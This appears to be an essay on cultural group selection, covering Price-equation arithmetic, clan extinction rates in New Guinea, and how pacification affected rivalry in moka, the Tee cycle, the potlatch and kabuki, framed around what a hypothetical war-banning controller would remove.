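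In a simple example, two groups have 1,000 people each. In the first, 80 percent of people take their quarrels to court, and in the second 20 percent do, so the average share is 0.500. The first group grows by a factor of 1.1, while the second stays the same size, a factor of 1.0. If nobody changes their habits, the next generation has 880 court users among 1,100 people in the first group and 200 among 1,000 in the second. That makes 1,080 court users among 2,100 people, or about 0.514. The equation gives the same increase, since the covariance of 0.015 divided by the average growth factor of 1.05 is about 0.014.

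The habit has become more common overall although nobody in either group has adopted it. At this pace the average share would take about 17 generations, or more than 400 years, to reach 0.7. It could never pass 0.8, because one group's growth can't push the average above that group's own share. Group selection uses up the differences it depends on, so it would soon stall if people never tried anything new.

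The last term of the equation can cancel the gain. Going to court is a nuisance, and some people will prefer to let others keep the peace. If one in every hundred people in each group stops using the courts each generation, the average still rises in the first generation, but only to 0.504. If two in every hundred stop, it falls to 0.494, even though the group with more court users is growing faster.

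Researchers measure the difference between groups with F<sub>ST</sub>, the fraction of a trait's total variation that lies between groups. It is 0 if the groups are identical, 1 if all the variation is between them, and 0.36 in the example. A trait that harms the individuals who have it can spread if its benefit to the group is more than (1 − F<sub>ST</sub>)/F<sub>ST</sub> times that harm. The benefit has to be about 1.8 times the harm when F<sub>ST</sub> is 0.36, and 99 times the harm when it is 0.01.

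The equation is the same however a group grew. The hundred extra people in the court-going group might be children, captives, or families who moved in. Researchers can also include copying by letting w stand for the number of people who learn their way of life from a group, wherever they live. If a controller banned war and the growth factors stayed the same, the result would not change. Whether the factors would stay the same depends on how groups have grown.

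### How often clans disappeared in New Guinea

In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson tried to find out whether groups have died out often enough for selection among them to matter. They used ethnographers' reports from New Guinea, where small clans had fought one another until recently. They counted a clan as extinct when it ceased to exist as a group, even if nearly all its members survived. Typically a clan lost a war to a neighbor, and the survivors fled and joined other clans where they had relatives.

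To compare places, they converted each count into a rate per generation of 25 years. If three clans out of nine disappear in fifty years, for example, the rate is 16.7 percent. Peter Turchin, in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, a post on his blog about the mathematical modeling of history, gives their results. The rate was 18 percent among the Mae Enga of the highlands, and across all the groups it ran from 1.6 to 31.3 percent, with a median of 16.7. Zhang and Mace cite the same research for a lower figure, 10 percent. The rates are easier to picture as the time it would take for half of the clans to disappear, if a rate stayed constant:

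| Clans lost per generation | Years until half are gone |
|---|---|
| 1.6 percent (lowest) | about 1,070 |
| 10 percent (Zhang and Mace's figure) | about 165 |
| 16.7 percent (median) | about 95 |
| 18 percent (Mae Enga) | about 87 |
| 31.3 percent (highest) | about 46 |

Rates from small samples can mislead. Losing one clan out of eight in ten years is enough to give a rate of 31.3 percent, and the same valley might have lost none in another decade.

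Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated that at such rates a trait that helped groups survive could spread to most of the groups in a region in about 500 to 1,000 years. That is fast enough to help explain how societies grew larger and more complex over the last ten thousand years. But it is too slow to explain a custom that changed within a lifetime, so most of the changes people notice in their own culture must have other causes.

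The New Guinea reports also contained little information about the customs of the winning and losing clans, so they show that clans vanished often enough for selection to work, but not that it favored any particular custom. There is better evidence of that for the Nuer and the Dinka, cattle-keeping peoples in what is now South Sudan, whom the anthropologist Raymond Kelly studied in the 1980s. Their customs about bridewealth, the cattle that a groom's family gives to the bride's, differed in a way that let the Nuer hold larger tribes together. The Nuer could therefore send more men into a fight, and in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries they expanded rapidly into Dinka territory. Many Dinka families survived and became Nuer.

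Absorption of this kind is common, so one culture can replace another even when most of the people who held the old one survive. The Comanche of the American plains captured slaves whose descendants were Comanche after a generation or two. A controller that counted only deaths would miss much of what conquest did to cultures.

A high death rate can also make war's effect on culture seem larger than it was. About 35 percent of Mae Enga men died from causes related to war. Yet New Guinea has more than a thousand languages, which could hardly have survived if whole peoples had regularly wiped each other out. Turchin attributes this to mountains and thick forest, which kept the fighting local, so a clan usually lost its land to another clan that spoke the same language and probably had many of the same customs. He contrasts New Guinea with the Eurasian steppe, where Iranian, Turkic and Mongolic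 speakers, and later Russians, each spread their languages across thousands of kilometers. If he is right, a controller that ended the Mae Enga's wars would have prevented about a third of men's deaths but removed very little selection between peoples.

### War and the spread of large states

Conquest matters more in explanations of why nearly everyone now lives in a large state. Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013), in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, built a computer model of Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. They divided the map into squares and placed a small farming community in each square where people farmed at the time. Communities could acquire institutions that hold large groups together, such as an organized bureaucracy or a shared religion. These institutions took resources to maintain, so communities tended to lose them unless war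 favored those that had them.

In the model, communities then attacked their neighbors. Those with more of these institutions were more likely to win, and the losers could end up with the winners' institutions. Chariots and cavalry, which spread outward from the steppe, made the fighting more intense, while mountains made attacks easier to resist. The model accounted for 65 percent of the variation in where historians have recorded large states. When the researchers removed the spread of military technology, the figure dropped to 16 percent.

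A fit of 65 percent is impressive for such a simple model, but because institutions in the model spread through conquest, the results can't show whether trade, migration or copying would have spread them nearly as well. The model also uses historical records for the spread of chariots and cavalry, and horses carried traders, tax collectors and messengers as well as soldiers. The model supports the view that war was a major cause of large states in this region, but one could imagine a history with less war in which much the same states formed.

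A later analysis by Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020), *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe predict the evolution*, points in a similar direction. It used three thousand years of data on the largest societies in Africa, Europe and Asia. These societies were more common where people had farmed longer and where the steppe was closer, with nearness to the steppe serving as a stand-in for the intensity of war. The analysis found no support for the popular idea that naturally fertile regions produced more large societies. The link with farming's age gives some support to slow, fairly peaceful accumulation, since institutions need time to develop whether or not anyone is fighting.

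These results are less independent than they may appear. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical research on history, lists sixteen works on the growth of complex societies. Eight are quantitative, and six of those use one database, Seshat, which codes historical societies by features such as size and government. Any errors or gaps in Seshat would affect all six.

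### Competition without conquest

Ancient DNA can sometimes show whether a way of life spread because its people replaced others or because others took it up. Zhang and Mace review examples of both. In Malawi, farmers whose ancestors came from western Africa almost completely replaced the earlier foragers. In Latvia and Ukraine, early farmers had no detectable ancestry from the Anatolian farmers who contributed notably to the population of central Europe, so local people probably took up farming themselves. In parts of Scandinavia, foragers and farmers lived in the same region for up to forty generations with little or no sign of farmer ancestry among the foragers.

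Even near-complete replacement of a population doesn't prove a massacre. Farming feeds more people on the same land, so farmers can outnumber foragers in a few centuries without fighting them. Disease can also greatly reduce a population. Farming populations in north-central China declined after about 2000 BCE, and researchers suspect a combination of plague and competition with expanding herders for land and copper. It is hard to tell from genes whether a people lost a war or had fewer surviving children. For most of prehistory, nobody knows how much of the competition was violent.

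Recent history has clearer examples of peaceful growth. Conservative Protestant churches in the United States grew relative to mainline churches during the twentieth century. The sociologists Michael Hout, Andrew Greeley and Melissa Wilde (2001) found that about three-quarters of the shift came from births, because women in conservative churches had more children and had them earlier. Many people had assumed that these churches were winning converts. In Latin America, evangelical churches gained on the Catholic Church mainly through missionary work.

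People also move to groups that work better. In a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, volunteers chose in each round between two groups that asked members to contribute to a common fund. In one, members could pay to punish those who gave little. Most people avoided that group at first, but nearly everyone had joined it by the end, because its members cooperated more and earned more. Migrants today also tend to move from countries with weak rule of law to countries where it is stronger, though higher wages are another reason to go.

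Business is the most developed case of competition among groups without killing. Firms have their own habits and training, and some grow while others go bankrupt. British firms made the first synthetic dyes in the nineteenth century. German firms then persuaded regional governments to support university chemists, hired their students, and built the first industrial research laboratories. By 1900 they dominated the world market. The British firms had faced less competition at home, which seems to have hurt them. Research on other industries has found that firms with little experience of competition, such as former monopolists, fail more often when they have to compete.

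Governments run this contest on purpose. They forbid monopolies, let badly managed firms close, and limit how long a patent can keep others from copying an invention. This suggests that a controller could end violence among competitors and still let them win and lose. But the comparison has a limit, because a fisherman whose people have disappeared can't replace his first language as easily as an employee of a bankrupt dye maker can find another job.

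War has also prompted some of the copying that looks peaceful. Britain and the United States adopted German-style research laboratories on a large scale only after big projects in the Second World War had shown how much organized research could achieve. Nobody has measured how much rulers would have copied their neighbors without the fear of invasion, so violent and peaceful competition are probably harder to separate than the four channels suggest.

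### The debate of 2016

In 2016, Richerson, Baldini, Bell and colleagues made the case for cultural group selection in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which published 27 replies with it. They argued that evidence could refute the theory, because it requires that people inherit culture fairly reliably, that groups differ in their norms and institutions, and that these differences often decide which groups succeed. If all three are true, we would also expect to find institutions that serve the group as a whole.

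The evidence for cultural inheritance is good. When an adult shows a child how to get food out of a box, the child copies even the pointless steps, while a chimpanzee tends to copy only the steps that get the food. Copying everything helps children learn skills that nobody around them fully understands. Preschool children also prefer to learn from people who share their accent, which helps neighboring groups stay different.

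Richerson and colleagues used opinion surveys from many countries and communities to measure cultural differences between groups. The values of F<sub>ST</sub>, the share of variation that lies between groups, were usually above 0.01, and some exceeded 0.6. An earlier comparison of neighboring nations had found that they differed about ten times as much in culture as in genes. Such gaps would make group selection much easier, because raising F<sub>ST</sub> from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the required ratio of benefit to cost from 99 to 9.

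Their best example of institutions that help groups compete is the Turkana, about a million herders in northern Kenya whom Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd studied. The Turkana have no central government, yet they mount cattle raids with an average of 315 men, most of whom are not close relatives. Raids between ethnic groups cause about half of all deaths among Turkana men, while violence among the Turkana themselves causes only about 1 percent. People punish men from their own area who show cowardice on a raid. When asked about imaginary raids, warriors strongly approved of stealing animals from another people and strongly disapproved of stealing from another Turkana territory, even though their own territory would have gained from both.

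This is hard to explain by loyalty to relatives or favors among friends, because the raiding parties are too large. But it doesn't show that Turkana norms spread because the Turkana defeated other peoples. Neighboring peoples raid in much the same way, so they may have copied the norms from one another or developed them separately.

Richerson and his colleagues had called their article a sketch of the evidence. Max Krasnow and Andrew Delton, among the harshest critics, replied that the evidence did not show that group selection explained anything about human cooperation. Others had long argued that people evolved in small bands to help relatives and return favors, and that the same instincts now make them generous to strangers in large societies. In this view, culture shapes how people cooperate but is not the underlying reason they do.

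The psychologist Steven Pinker had raised a different objection in *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012). Genes change at random and selection does all the shaping, whereas people often design institutions deliberately. An empire's success also usually means its wealth or power, not how many copies of itself it leaves. If the Romans prospered because clever people worked out how to run an army, calling it selection adds little to what historians already say. This is a fair complaint about loose uses of the term, but it has less force where researchers can count groups and see which of them grew, as they can with churches, firms and New Guinea clans.

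Some critics doubt that imitation belongs under the same heading. The economist Collins, in *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, asks why a custom copied from a successful neighbor would spread inside the new group unless it helped the individuals who took it up, in which case self-interest would explain the spread. Boyd and Richerson answer in *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* with a model of groups that have settled on different norms, each of which holds because anyone who breaks it alone does worse. A single villager gains nothing by taking a dispute to a court that nobody else accepts. But if enough people near the border copy their more prosperous neighbors, it makes sense for everybody to use the court. In the model, a good norm can spread quickly this way.

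The dispute over whether to call that group selection is partly about words. What matters for a controller is that the norm spreads without a war, at least in the model. Even the theory's defenders admitted in 2016 that they had not measured the strength of any form of cultural group selection, and that this work had barely begun. The case that groups compete through their cultures is therefore fairly strong, but the case that this competition explains much of human cooperation is much weaker.

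### Robin Hanson's worry about shared values

The economist Robin Hanson thinks competition among cultures has already become too weak. In his 2024 essay *Beware Cultural Drift* and many blog posts, he argues that shared values can evolve well only if there are many cultures, selection among them is strong, and each changes slowly enough for selection to weed out mistakes. He thinks all three conditions have deteriorated over the last few centuries.

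A few centuries ago, the world had a vast number of peasant communities with their own customs. Most lived close to hunger, and famine, disease or war could easily destroy a community with bad customs. Nation-states later merged these communities through schools, armies and newspapers, and Hanson thinks the world's elites are now merging national cultures into one. Wealth, medicine and peace now let societies survive mistakes that would once have ruined them. Values also change faster, often because activists press for changes that nobody has tested over generations. In Price's terms, the covariance between groups shrinks while the changes inside each group grow.

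Hanson's concern about slowing cultural evolution is limited to things that people mostly have to share, such as what earns respect, when adults should marry, and how a career ranks against children. Tools, business methods and recipes, by contrast, can vary within one society, and competition improves them faster than ever. A couple can buy an unusual car, but they can't easily live by an unusual idea of success when all their friends, employers and relatives have the ordinary one.

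Hanson's main evidence is that people are having fewer children. More than half of all countries now have birth rates too low to keep their populations steady without immigration, and many have stayed there for decades. He thinks the trend will reverse only if cultures change or others replace them. He expects that small, inward-looking groups with large families, such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews, may eventually outnumber everyone else.

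Selection by births can still be strong. The Amish population doubles every twenty years, so it grows by a factor of about 2.4 in a generation of 25 years, while a country where women average 1.4 children shrinks by about a third. That gap is far larger than the one between 1.1 and 1.0 in the example of the courts. If the Amish kept doubling every twenty years, 400,000 of them would become more than 300 million in about two hundred years. No group's birth rate is likely to stay so high for so long. Still, peace does not seem to have ended selection among cultures, though selection by births works slowly while the fast-growing groups are small.

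Falling birth rates can also be explained without assuming that values have drifted. Reliable contraception arrived, children became expensive to raise, and far more women gained schooling and paid work. Many people would call some of these changes improvements. A low birth rate is still a serious problem for a culture whose members want it to continue, but one bad outcome doesn't show that most shared values have been getting worse.

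Hanson's argument also depends on the world merging into one culture, and the evidence for this is mixed. Languages are disappearing, and educated people in distant capitals watch the same films. But Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) compared values surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that national values had moved further apart on average. Wealthy Western countries had become more tolerant and individualistic much faster than the rest. Hanson could reply that elites, who have more influence over laws and schools, are converging even if whole populations are not. That may be right, but surveys of the general public can't show whether elites are converging.

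For a controller, the most important reply is that people can correct a bad custom on purpose, without waiting for the society that has it to fail. Most rich countries greatly reduced smoking in about fifty years through research, taxes and changing manners. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich also treat selection as only one of the forces that shape culture. People invent with a purpose and copy whatever seems to work, so a change need not be random even if no group has been selected for it. The three researchers also hoped that understanding cultural evolution would help societies improve their institutions fast enough to keep up with new technology.

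Smoking is an easy case, though, because almost everyone agreed that lung cancer was bad. Deliberate correction is harder when people disagree about the goal, or when the habit is part of how they want to live. South Korea has spent heavily since the mid-2000s to persuade people to have more children, and its fertility rate still fell to 0.72 children per woman in 2023. Hanson's strongest point is that a society judges its reforms by the values it has at the time. If those values have drifted, the reformers may push them further in the same direction and count this as progress. Selection from outside avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the society's own values.

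Deliberate correction can therefore replace a good deal of selection, but only if somebody can notice mistakes that most people don't regard as mistakes. Disagreement among cultures helps because each can see faults the others miss. A single controller with fixed goals would be a poor substitute for several cultures because, as Bostrom pointed out about singletons, it would have no outside societies to learn from.

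### What a ban on war would remove

Conquest is only one of the four channels, but losing it could matter a good deal. Unlike the other channels, conquest can change the courts, schools and taxes of an entire people within a generation, even where the old rulers would never have agreed. A government that profits from its own corruption has little reason to copy an honest one, and if it also closes its borders, its people can't leave for somewhere better.

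Institutions are also harder to copy than tools. A coastal fisherman can copy an inland boat and find out within a week whether it floats. He can't copy a court this way, because outsiders seldom see all the unwritten habits that make it work, and it is of little use until most people accept it. When trade grew too large for the medieval merchants of Genoa to rely on personal reputation, they turned to a legal system already familiar from the Church's law. If the other channels mostly spread what is easy to see and try, a peaceful world might go on improving its boats and songs while its deeper institutions changed more slowly.

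Suppose, purely for illustration, that in the earlier example conquest accounted for 0.06 of the court-going group's growth advantage of 0.1, and births and newcomers accounted for the rest. A ban on war would then lower the group's growth factor from 1.1 to 1.04. If nobody gave up the habit, the courts would still spread, but the average would take about 41 generations to reach 0.7 instead of 17. If one person in every hundred gave up the habit each generation, the average would fall at once to 0.496, whereas without the ban it would rise to 0.504. A ban on war could thus reverse the direction of some changes without touching the customs themselves, especially for customs that help the group but burden its members somewhat.

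Nobody knows how much of the competition between cultures was war, and the share surely differs from trait to trait. The evidence for conquest is strongest for traits that let large states form and hold together. It is weak for the growth of churches, and competition among firms has worked without conquest. DNA evidence suggests that farming spread both by farmers replacing other populations and by others adopting it, but can't show how violent the replacement was. The coastal villagers' songs, marriages and initiation probably changed mostly through copying and invention, even when the villagers were at war, although the raids will have affected which neighbors they copied.

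Even where selection between cultures worked well, its results were not necessarily good. Selection favors customs that spread, and when they spread by conquest, it favors those that help win wars. Among the Turkana, these include admiration for men who rob other peoples. Democracies have tended to win their wars over the last two hundred years, which may have helped democracy spread, but the Comanche grew partly by taking slaves. Richerson and colleagues note that the religions and ideologies that bind a group together sometimes also teach it to fear and hate outsiders. If a custom has lasted through a thousand years of raiding, we know that a people can keep it and survive raids, but not that it is fair to the people who live under it.

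Hanson's argument depends only on the weaker claim that a culture with badly maladapted values will eventually shrink or disappear, whatever anyone thinks of those values. Someone can accept this and still prefer the unselected change. The villagers who want to open the initiation to girls needn't show that villages with mixed initiations grow faster. But if those villages grow more slowly, the reformers will have to win enough converts in each generation to make up the difference, and after a ban on war their rivals will have to do the same.

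## What happened to cultural rivalry after fighting was stopped

Several peoples have already lived through part of what the coastal villagers would face. British and Canadian authorities ended warfare on the northwest coast of North America in the nineteenth century, and Australian officials did the same in the New Guinea highlands in the twentieth. In Japan, one family of military rulers kept the peace for two and a half centuries. Some of these peoples went on competing by other means, and one gave up many of its exchanges and rituals along with its wars. These cases can't isolate the effect of ending war, because the power that stopped the fighting always changed other things too.

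### Gift contests at Mount Hagen

The Melpa speakers around Mount Hagen, in what is now Papua New Guinea, lived in clans without chiefs. They followed big-men, who kept their influence only while they could persuade people and organize large exchanges. Clans often fought their neighbors and eventually had to make peace. Ongka, a big-man, told the anthropologist Andrew Strathern that men stopped fighting only when they were all tired and badly wounded. *The Rope of Moka* (Strathern 1971) reports that a big-man would then remind both sides of the marriages between them, and they would exchange cooked pork.

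Europeans arrived in the highlands around 1930. *One Father, One Blood* (Strathern 1972) describes officials, gold prospectors and missionaries moving in together, each group with its own aims. The Australians effectively pacified the area only after 1945 (Strathern 1993, *Violence and Political Change in Papua New Guinea*). Hageners then put more and more effort into moka, a system of ceremonial gifts that predated the peace.

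A moka starts months before the main event, when the people who will receive the big gift put its donors in debt by giving them shells, pigs and legs of pork. At the event, the donors give back more than they received, in front of a crowd. Returning the same value would only clear the debt. Strathern explains that, strictly speaking, only the part above the debt is moka, and only that part brings prestige. The receivers can win prestige in turn only by giving back an even larger amount later.

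Stewart and Strathern (2002), in *Transformations of Monetary Symbols in the Highlands of Papua New Guinea*, describe a moka of August 1964 in which two neighboring clans, the Kundmbo and the Yelipi, used Australian money for the first time. Twelve men from one part of the Kundmbo had earlier received £51 from the Yelipi. They added £36 and gave back £87. The Kundmbo laid their money on the ground in three rows. One row paid the debt, another was the extra, and the last was new money to prompt the Yelipi to make a return. If both sides had kept adding in the same proportion, the Yelipi would next have given about £148, and the Kundmbo about £253 after that. A contest like this can't keep growing for long unless new wealth keeps coming in.

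No court enforced these debts. A man who got less than he expected could shame his partner by complaining loudly on the ceremonial ground during the exchange, which Strathern notes was his only effective remedy. The other men there would remember which donor had fallen short.

Moka was a contest between groups as well as between individual big-men. Strathern writes that the groups were mostly allies that had once been enemies. This limited how far moka could replace war, because a clan's worst enemies mostly took no part in it. In *'Smoke in the Hills, Gunfire in the Valley'*, Henry (2005) found a similar limit in the nearby Nebilyer Valley, where people traditionally paid compensation for war deaths to allies and minor enemies but never to major ones. She also cites the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's point that such payments help a group gather allies for its next war.

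The end of fighting was only one reason moka grew. The Australians brought in great numbers of pearl shells to pay for food and labor, which allowed far more men to take part. Stewart and Strathern think a growing shell trade from the south coast had already enlarged the moka before Europeans arrived. Moka may have kept growing with the supply of shells even if the clans had kept fighting, and the contest might have been much smaller if peace had come without new shells.

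Hageners also changed the contest over time. They had stopped using the smaller shells by the 1960s and replaced pearl shells with money in the early 1970s. Ru, who had taken part, said in 1999 that nobody had made a speech proposing the change and that he didn't miss the shells. A heritage official who described moka in 1955 would probably have listed pearl shells as essential to it.

The contest was hard on women, who did most of the work of raising the pigs, and a leading man needed several wives to keep up with his rivals. Ndamba, an old Kundmbo big-man, hoped that the 1964 moka would stop the Yelipi from using sorcery against his clan's young men, who gambled with young Yelipi men. The two clans had also been stealing each other's pigs. Moka let people manage this hostility but did not make them friendly.

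### Why the fighting came back

Fighting returned to the highlands in the 1970s, about thirty years after the Australians had stopped it. Strathern gives many causes. The government had taken powers away from the patrol officers who used to settle disputes locally, coffee prices had fallen, cash crops had used up land in some areas, and neither the courts nor the missions had replaced the older ways of restraining people. Papua New Guinea became independent in 1975, and many highlanders had never wanted the new government.

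The peace also had a weakness from the start. When one clan killed a member of another, the killers' clan paid compensation, partly because the victim's clan might otherwise attack. The Australians banned such attacks but gave the victim's clan no legal way to claim the payment. Their courts tried individual killers and left debts between clans to custom. Officials sometimes used their prestige to get clans to pay, but this worked only while people respected or feared them.

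A controller that stopped the raids between the coast and the inland country would face the same difficulty. If an inland family had always paid for a drowned or murdered fisherman because his cousins might come for revenge, the payments could stop once the cousins were no longer a threat. The controller would then have to enforce the payments itself, or let the two peoples find some other penalty.

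Karen Brison (1995), reviewing Strathern's book *Voices of Conflict*, summarizes his view that rivalry moved from war to moka under the Australians and then back to war. Some coffee growers became much richer than their neighbors, and gangs of young men began to rob them. Clans that once would have accepted a settlement now thought their guns could win them more. People could also avoid their exchange obligations by joining churches that opposed such gifts.

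Elections gave clans something new to fight over. Strathern reports that candidates outbid each other to buy votes, and that people suspected some politicians of supplying guns to their supporters. Although elections were meant to be peaceful, they could make rivalry more dangerous because they could involve far more people than a moka and gave the winner access to public money.

In the Nebilyer Valley, two large tribes, the Ulka and the Kulka, fought on and off until they signed a peace agreement in 1997. Henry describes pastors who stood on the battlefields from three in the morning for nearly three months in 1994, with decorated crosses and church flags, so that the fighters had to go elsewhere. After the agreement, some men on the Ulka side discussed a new custom in which each tribe would name three of its dead and ask the other to pay compensation for them. This would have extended compensation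 to major enemies, but they had not yet agreed on it when Henry interviewed them in 2000.

Moka declined in the 1990s. People spent more on single large payments for killings, on marriage payments and on elections. Moka had lasted about half a century after the Australians pacified the area, but it had served as a substitute for war for only about half that time.

### The Enga before colonial rule

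The Enga, who live west of Mount Hagen, had turned much of their rivalry into exchange before any outside power told them to stop fighting. *A Historical Ethnography of the Enga Economy of Papua New Guinea* (Wiessner, Tumu and Pupu 2024) reconstructs how they did it from the oral histories of 110 tribes, which elders had learned in the men's houses. The sweet potato reached the Enga about 350 to 400 years ago and let them grow more food, feed many more pigs and settle higher land. Their population grew, and these changes also led to wars and migrations.

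Clan leaders wanted to use the new wealth to build their reputations, but they could only propose larger feasts and exchanges, which clan meetings accepted or rejected. Wiessner and colleagues argue that economic growth could easily have led to chaos. The Enga avoided this by using rituals, including bachelor rites and an ancestor cult, to change what people valued and make wider cooperation acceptable. The result was the Tee cycle, a chain of pig exchanges that linked some 40,000 people in 355 clans by the time Europeans arrived. Leaders kept changing it because it might otherwise have become too large to sustain.

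Some wars even became part of the exchange system. In what Wiessner and colleagues call the Great Ceremonial Wars, large alliances fought long battles under agreed rules while other clans housed and fed them. The exchanges that followed were a major purpose of these wars. The wars ended around the time of the first Australian patrols, and the Tee cycle took over much of their role.

The Enga case shows that a people can turn rivalry into exchange without an outside peacekeeper, but it does not show that doing so brings peace. Ordinary wars over land and insults continued alongside the Tee, including very deadly ones among the Mae Enga. The Tee gave ambitious men another way to win, which may have reduced the killing, though nobody can measure by how much. The researchers also relied on what elders remembered in the 1980s and later, and leaders who organized famous exchanges are easier to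 remember than those who failed.

Colonial officials and missionaries moved into the whole region after the Second World War. The Tee continued for some decades, and anthropologists were still studying it in the 1970s. War later returned to the Enga too, and guns made it much deadlier. Wiessner told Live Science, in *Old Traditions Ease Tribes' Modern Warfare*, that face-to-face societies have effective ways of making peace, but these stop working when people have to deal with strangers.

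### The Wiru give up war and cults together

The Wiru, about 20,000 people south of Mount Hagen, had a different experience. Australian administration effectively began there only in the 1960s. Clark studied Takuru, a Wiru settlement of about 400 people, from 1980 to 1982. His *From Cults to Christianity* (1985) describes how the Wiru quickly abandoned warfare, their cults and many of their exchanges when they faced labor-intensive development schemes and a strong missionary campaign at the same time.

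Men had used the cults to deal with spirits, and joining in a cult also showed which group a man belonged to. Church attendance came to show this instead, so that a clan became something like a denomination as well as a group of relatives. Men could now also win status through wage work and church positions. The Wiru kept making payments at births, marriages and deaths, partly in money, and Clark stresses that much of the old way of thinking continued beneath the new forms.

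A Wesleyan mission had set up the school in Takuru and strongly influenced who taught there and what they taught. Patten would ask how much control the Wiru still had over the upbringing of their children. They had lost a good part of it at the same time as their wars were stopped. The schools, churches and work schemes left little room for the old practices, so nobody had to ban each one separately.

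The Hageners may have kept their contest going because change came to them more slowly, or because their exchanges already differed from those of the Wiru before Europeans came. The Hageners had about thirty years between the first Europeans and the Lutheran campaign against moka in the 1960s, whereas the Wiru met officials, missionaries and paid labor almost all at once. The Hageners also had a very large exchange network that could absorb rivalry between clans. Wiru exchanges centered more on events in people's lives, so they may have been harder to turn into a contest between groups.

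The Duna, farther west, had traded salt for cowrie shells with their neighbors. Stewart and Strathern report that this trade collapsed after the Australians began selling cheap salt in stores. No official had meant to end it. A controller could also unintentionally end trade on the coast by giving people something better than what they used to make for one another.

### The potlatch

The Kwakwaka'wakw, whom older books call the Kwakiutl, live on northern Vancouver Island and the nearby mainland. A family that holds a potlatch displays the dances, names and ranks it claims, and pays its guests with gifts for witnessing the display. Guests who accept the gifts acknowledge the claim. Before the twentieth century, the gifts were often blankets, and a rival could dispute a claim by giving away more.

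In *Fighting with Property* (1950), the anthropologist Helen Codere argued that this contest had taken the place of war. She quoted the people themselves, who spoke of "wars of property" instead of "wars with blood". ABC BookWorld, a guide to British Columbia's authors, reports her claim that the change took less than twenty years from European contact. She seems to have meant lasting contact, which began in 1849 when the Hudson's Bay Company built a trading fort among them, rather than the first known European visit in 1792. British warships had attacked several villages by the mid-1860s, and warfare ended at about the same time.

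Potlatches grew in these decades, from hundreds of blankets given away to thousands. Peace was again only one of the reasons. The Kwakwaka'wakw could now earn money from furs, fishing and canneries, and blankets had become cheap. Disease had also killed most of the population, probably more than three-quarters of it between the 1830s and the 1920s. This left many ranks with no obvious heir, so distant relatives and newly rich families competed for them, and they might have done so even if the wars had continued.

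Later anthropologists criticized Codere's picture. Philip Drucker and Robert Heizer argued in 1967 that contests between rivals were unusual, and that most potlatches simply confirmed someone's right to a name or rank. Codere herself had written in 1956 about the friendly, joking side of these events. In the 2018 conference talk *Flatten the enemy*, Angelbeck objected that scholars still give too much weight to lavish giving and warfare by gifts, and compared their interpretations with Indigenous views of the ceremony. If these critics are right, the potlatch had several purposes all along, and peace made one of them, rivalry, more prominent for a time.

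Canada then tried to abolish the potlatch. Missionaries saw it as an obstacle to getting people to save, work steadily and become Christians. The magazine Fifth Estate quotes the demand that it was "absolutely necessary to put this practice down". Parliament made the potlatch a crime from 1885. The authorities struggled to enforce the ban at first, but after a large potlatch in 1921 they prosecuted dozens of people and sent about twenty to prison. Officials also pressed families to hand over their masks and other treasures. Parliament dropped the ban in 1951.

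People went on holding potlatches in remote villages, or handed out the gifts at Christmas. Codere notes one potlatch in 1936 but calls the information for the previous twenty-five years most inadequate. This is unsurprising, since a host who talked about his potlatch could go to prison. Families have held potlatches openly again since the 1950s, and they won back many of the treasures from museums. The potlatch outlasted a ban of sixty-six years, though many songs and dances probably disappeared in that time.

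Canada banned the potlatch, a gift-giving contest, when it was no longer helping anyone go to war. Officials thought it was wasteful and un-Christian. An extensive controller might also ban it, but because a chief's boast that he will flatten his rival with gifts sounds like a threat to peace. That ban would remove one of the ways people had competed without killing each other.

### Kabuki under the Tokugawa shoguns

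Japan had the longest of these periods of peace. Tokugawa Ieyasu won control of the country in 1600, became shogun (military ruler) in 1603, and destroyed his last serious rivals in 1615. His family ruled until 1868. After a large rebellion in 1637 and 1638, Japan had no major war for more than two centuries, although peasants often rose against their lords.

The shoguns left some 260 lords to govern their own domains but made it very hard for them to rebel. Lords needed permission to repair a castle or arrange a marriage. From 1635, most of them had to spend every other year in Edo, now Tokyo, and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. The shoguns also fixed people's ranks largely by birth, with warriors at the top and merchants officially near the bottom. They suppressed Christianity and limited foreign trade to a few closely controlled channels.

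Rivalry continued within these limits. Lords competed over the splendor of their processions and mansions, and promoted local crafts to pay for them. Even rich merchants could not easily become warriors, so they spent a good deal on fashion, books, restaurants and theater. Kabuki, which grew out of popular dancing and comedy, depended on their money.

A woman named Okuni, who claimed to be a shrine attendant, is said to have started kabuki in Kyoto around 1603. She performed dances and comic scenes, sometimes dressed as a man, and troupes of women copied her. Many of the performers were also prostitutes, and customers fought over them. The shogunate banned women from the stage in 1629. Troupes of teenage boys replaced them, the same trouble followed, and the shogunate banned the boys in 1652. The following year it let the theaters reopen with adult men, who had to shave off the forelocks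 that had made the boys attractive.

Kabuki changed in ways no official had planned. Managers could no longer rely so much on their performers' looks, so they put more work into plots and acting. Some men specialized in women's roles and developed a highly stylized way of playing them. By 1700, actors in Edo were known for a violent, heroic style, while those in Kyoto and Osaka had a gentler one. Critics published booklets every year that graded the actors, so theaters and cities competed in public.

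Writers got around censorship too. The government banned plays about recent events among the warriors. In 1703 it ordered forty-six samurai to kill themselves after they avenged their lord's death. The most famous play about them, from 1748, moved the story to the fourteenth century and changed the names, but audiences knew what it was about.

Still, the bans did lasting harm. Women could not appear on the public kabuki stage for more than two centuries, and the theater that developed without them is not evidence that excluding them was justified. The shogunate also licensed only a few theaters in Edo. It closed one of them in 1714 after a scandal, and in the 1840s it forced the rest to move to the edge of the city and banished the leading actor for living too luxuriously.

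The shoguns treated noh, an older form of theater, far better than kabuki. They paid its actors, used it at state ceremonies and expected the troupes to keep their inherited forms. Performances grew slower and more solemn, and few new plays joined the repertoire. Something similar happened to pansori when South Korea certified its singers. Kabuki changed much more than noh, despite government harassment, because its actors had to please a paying audience.

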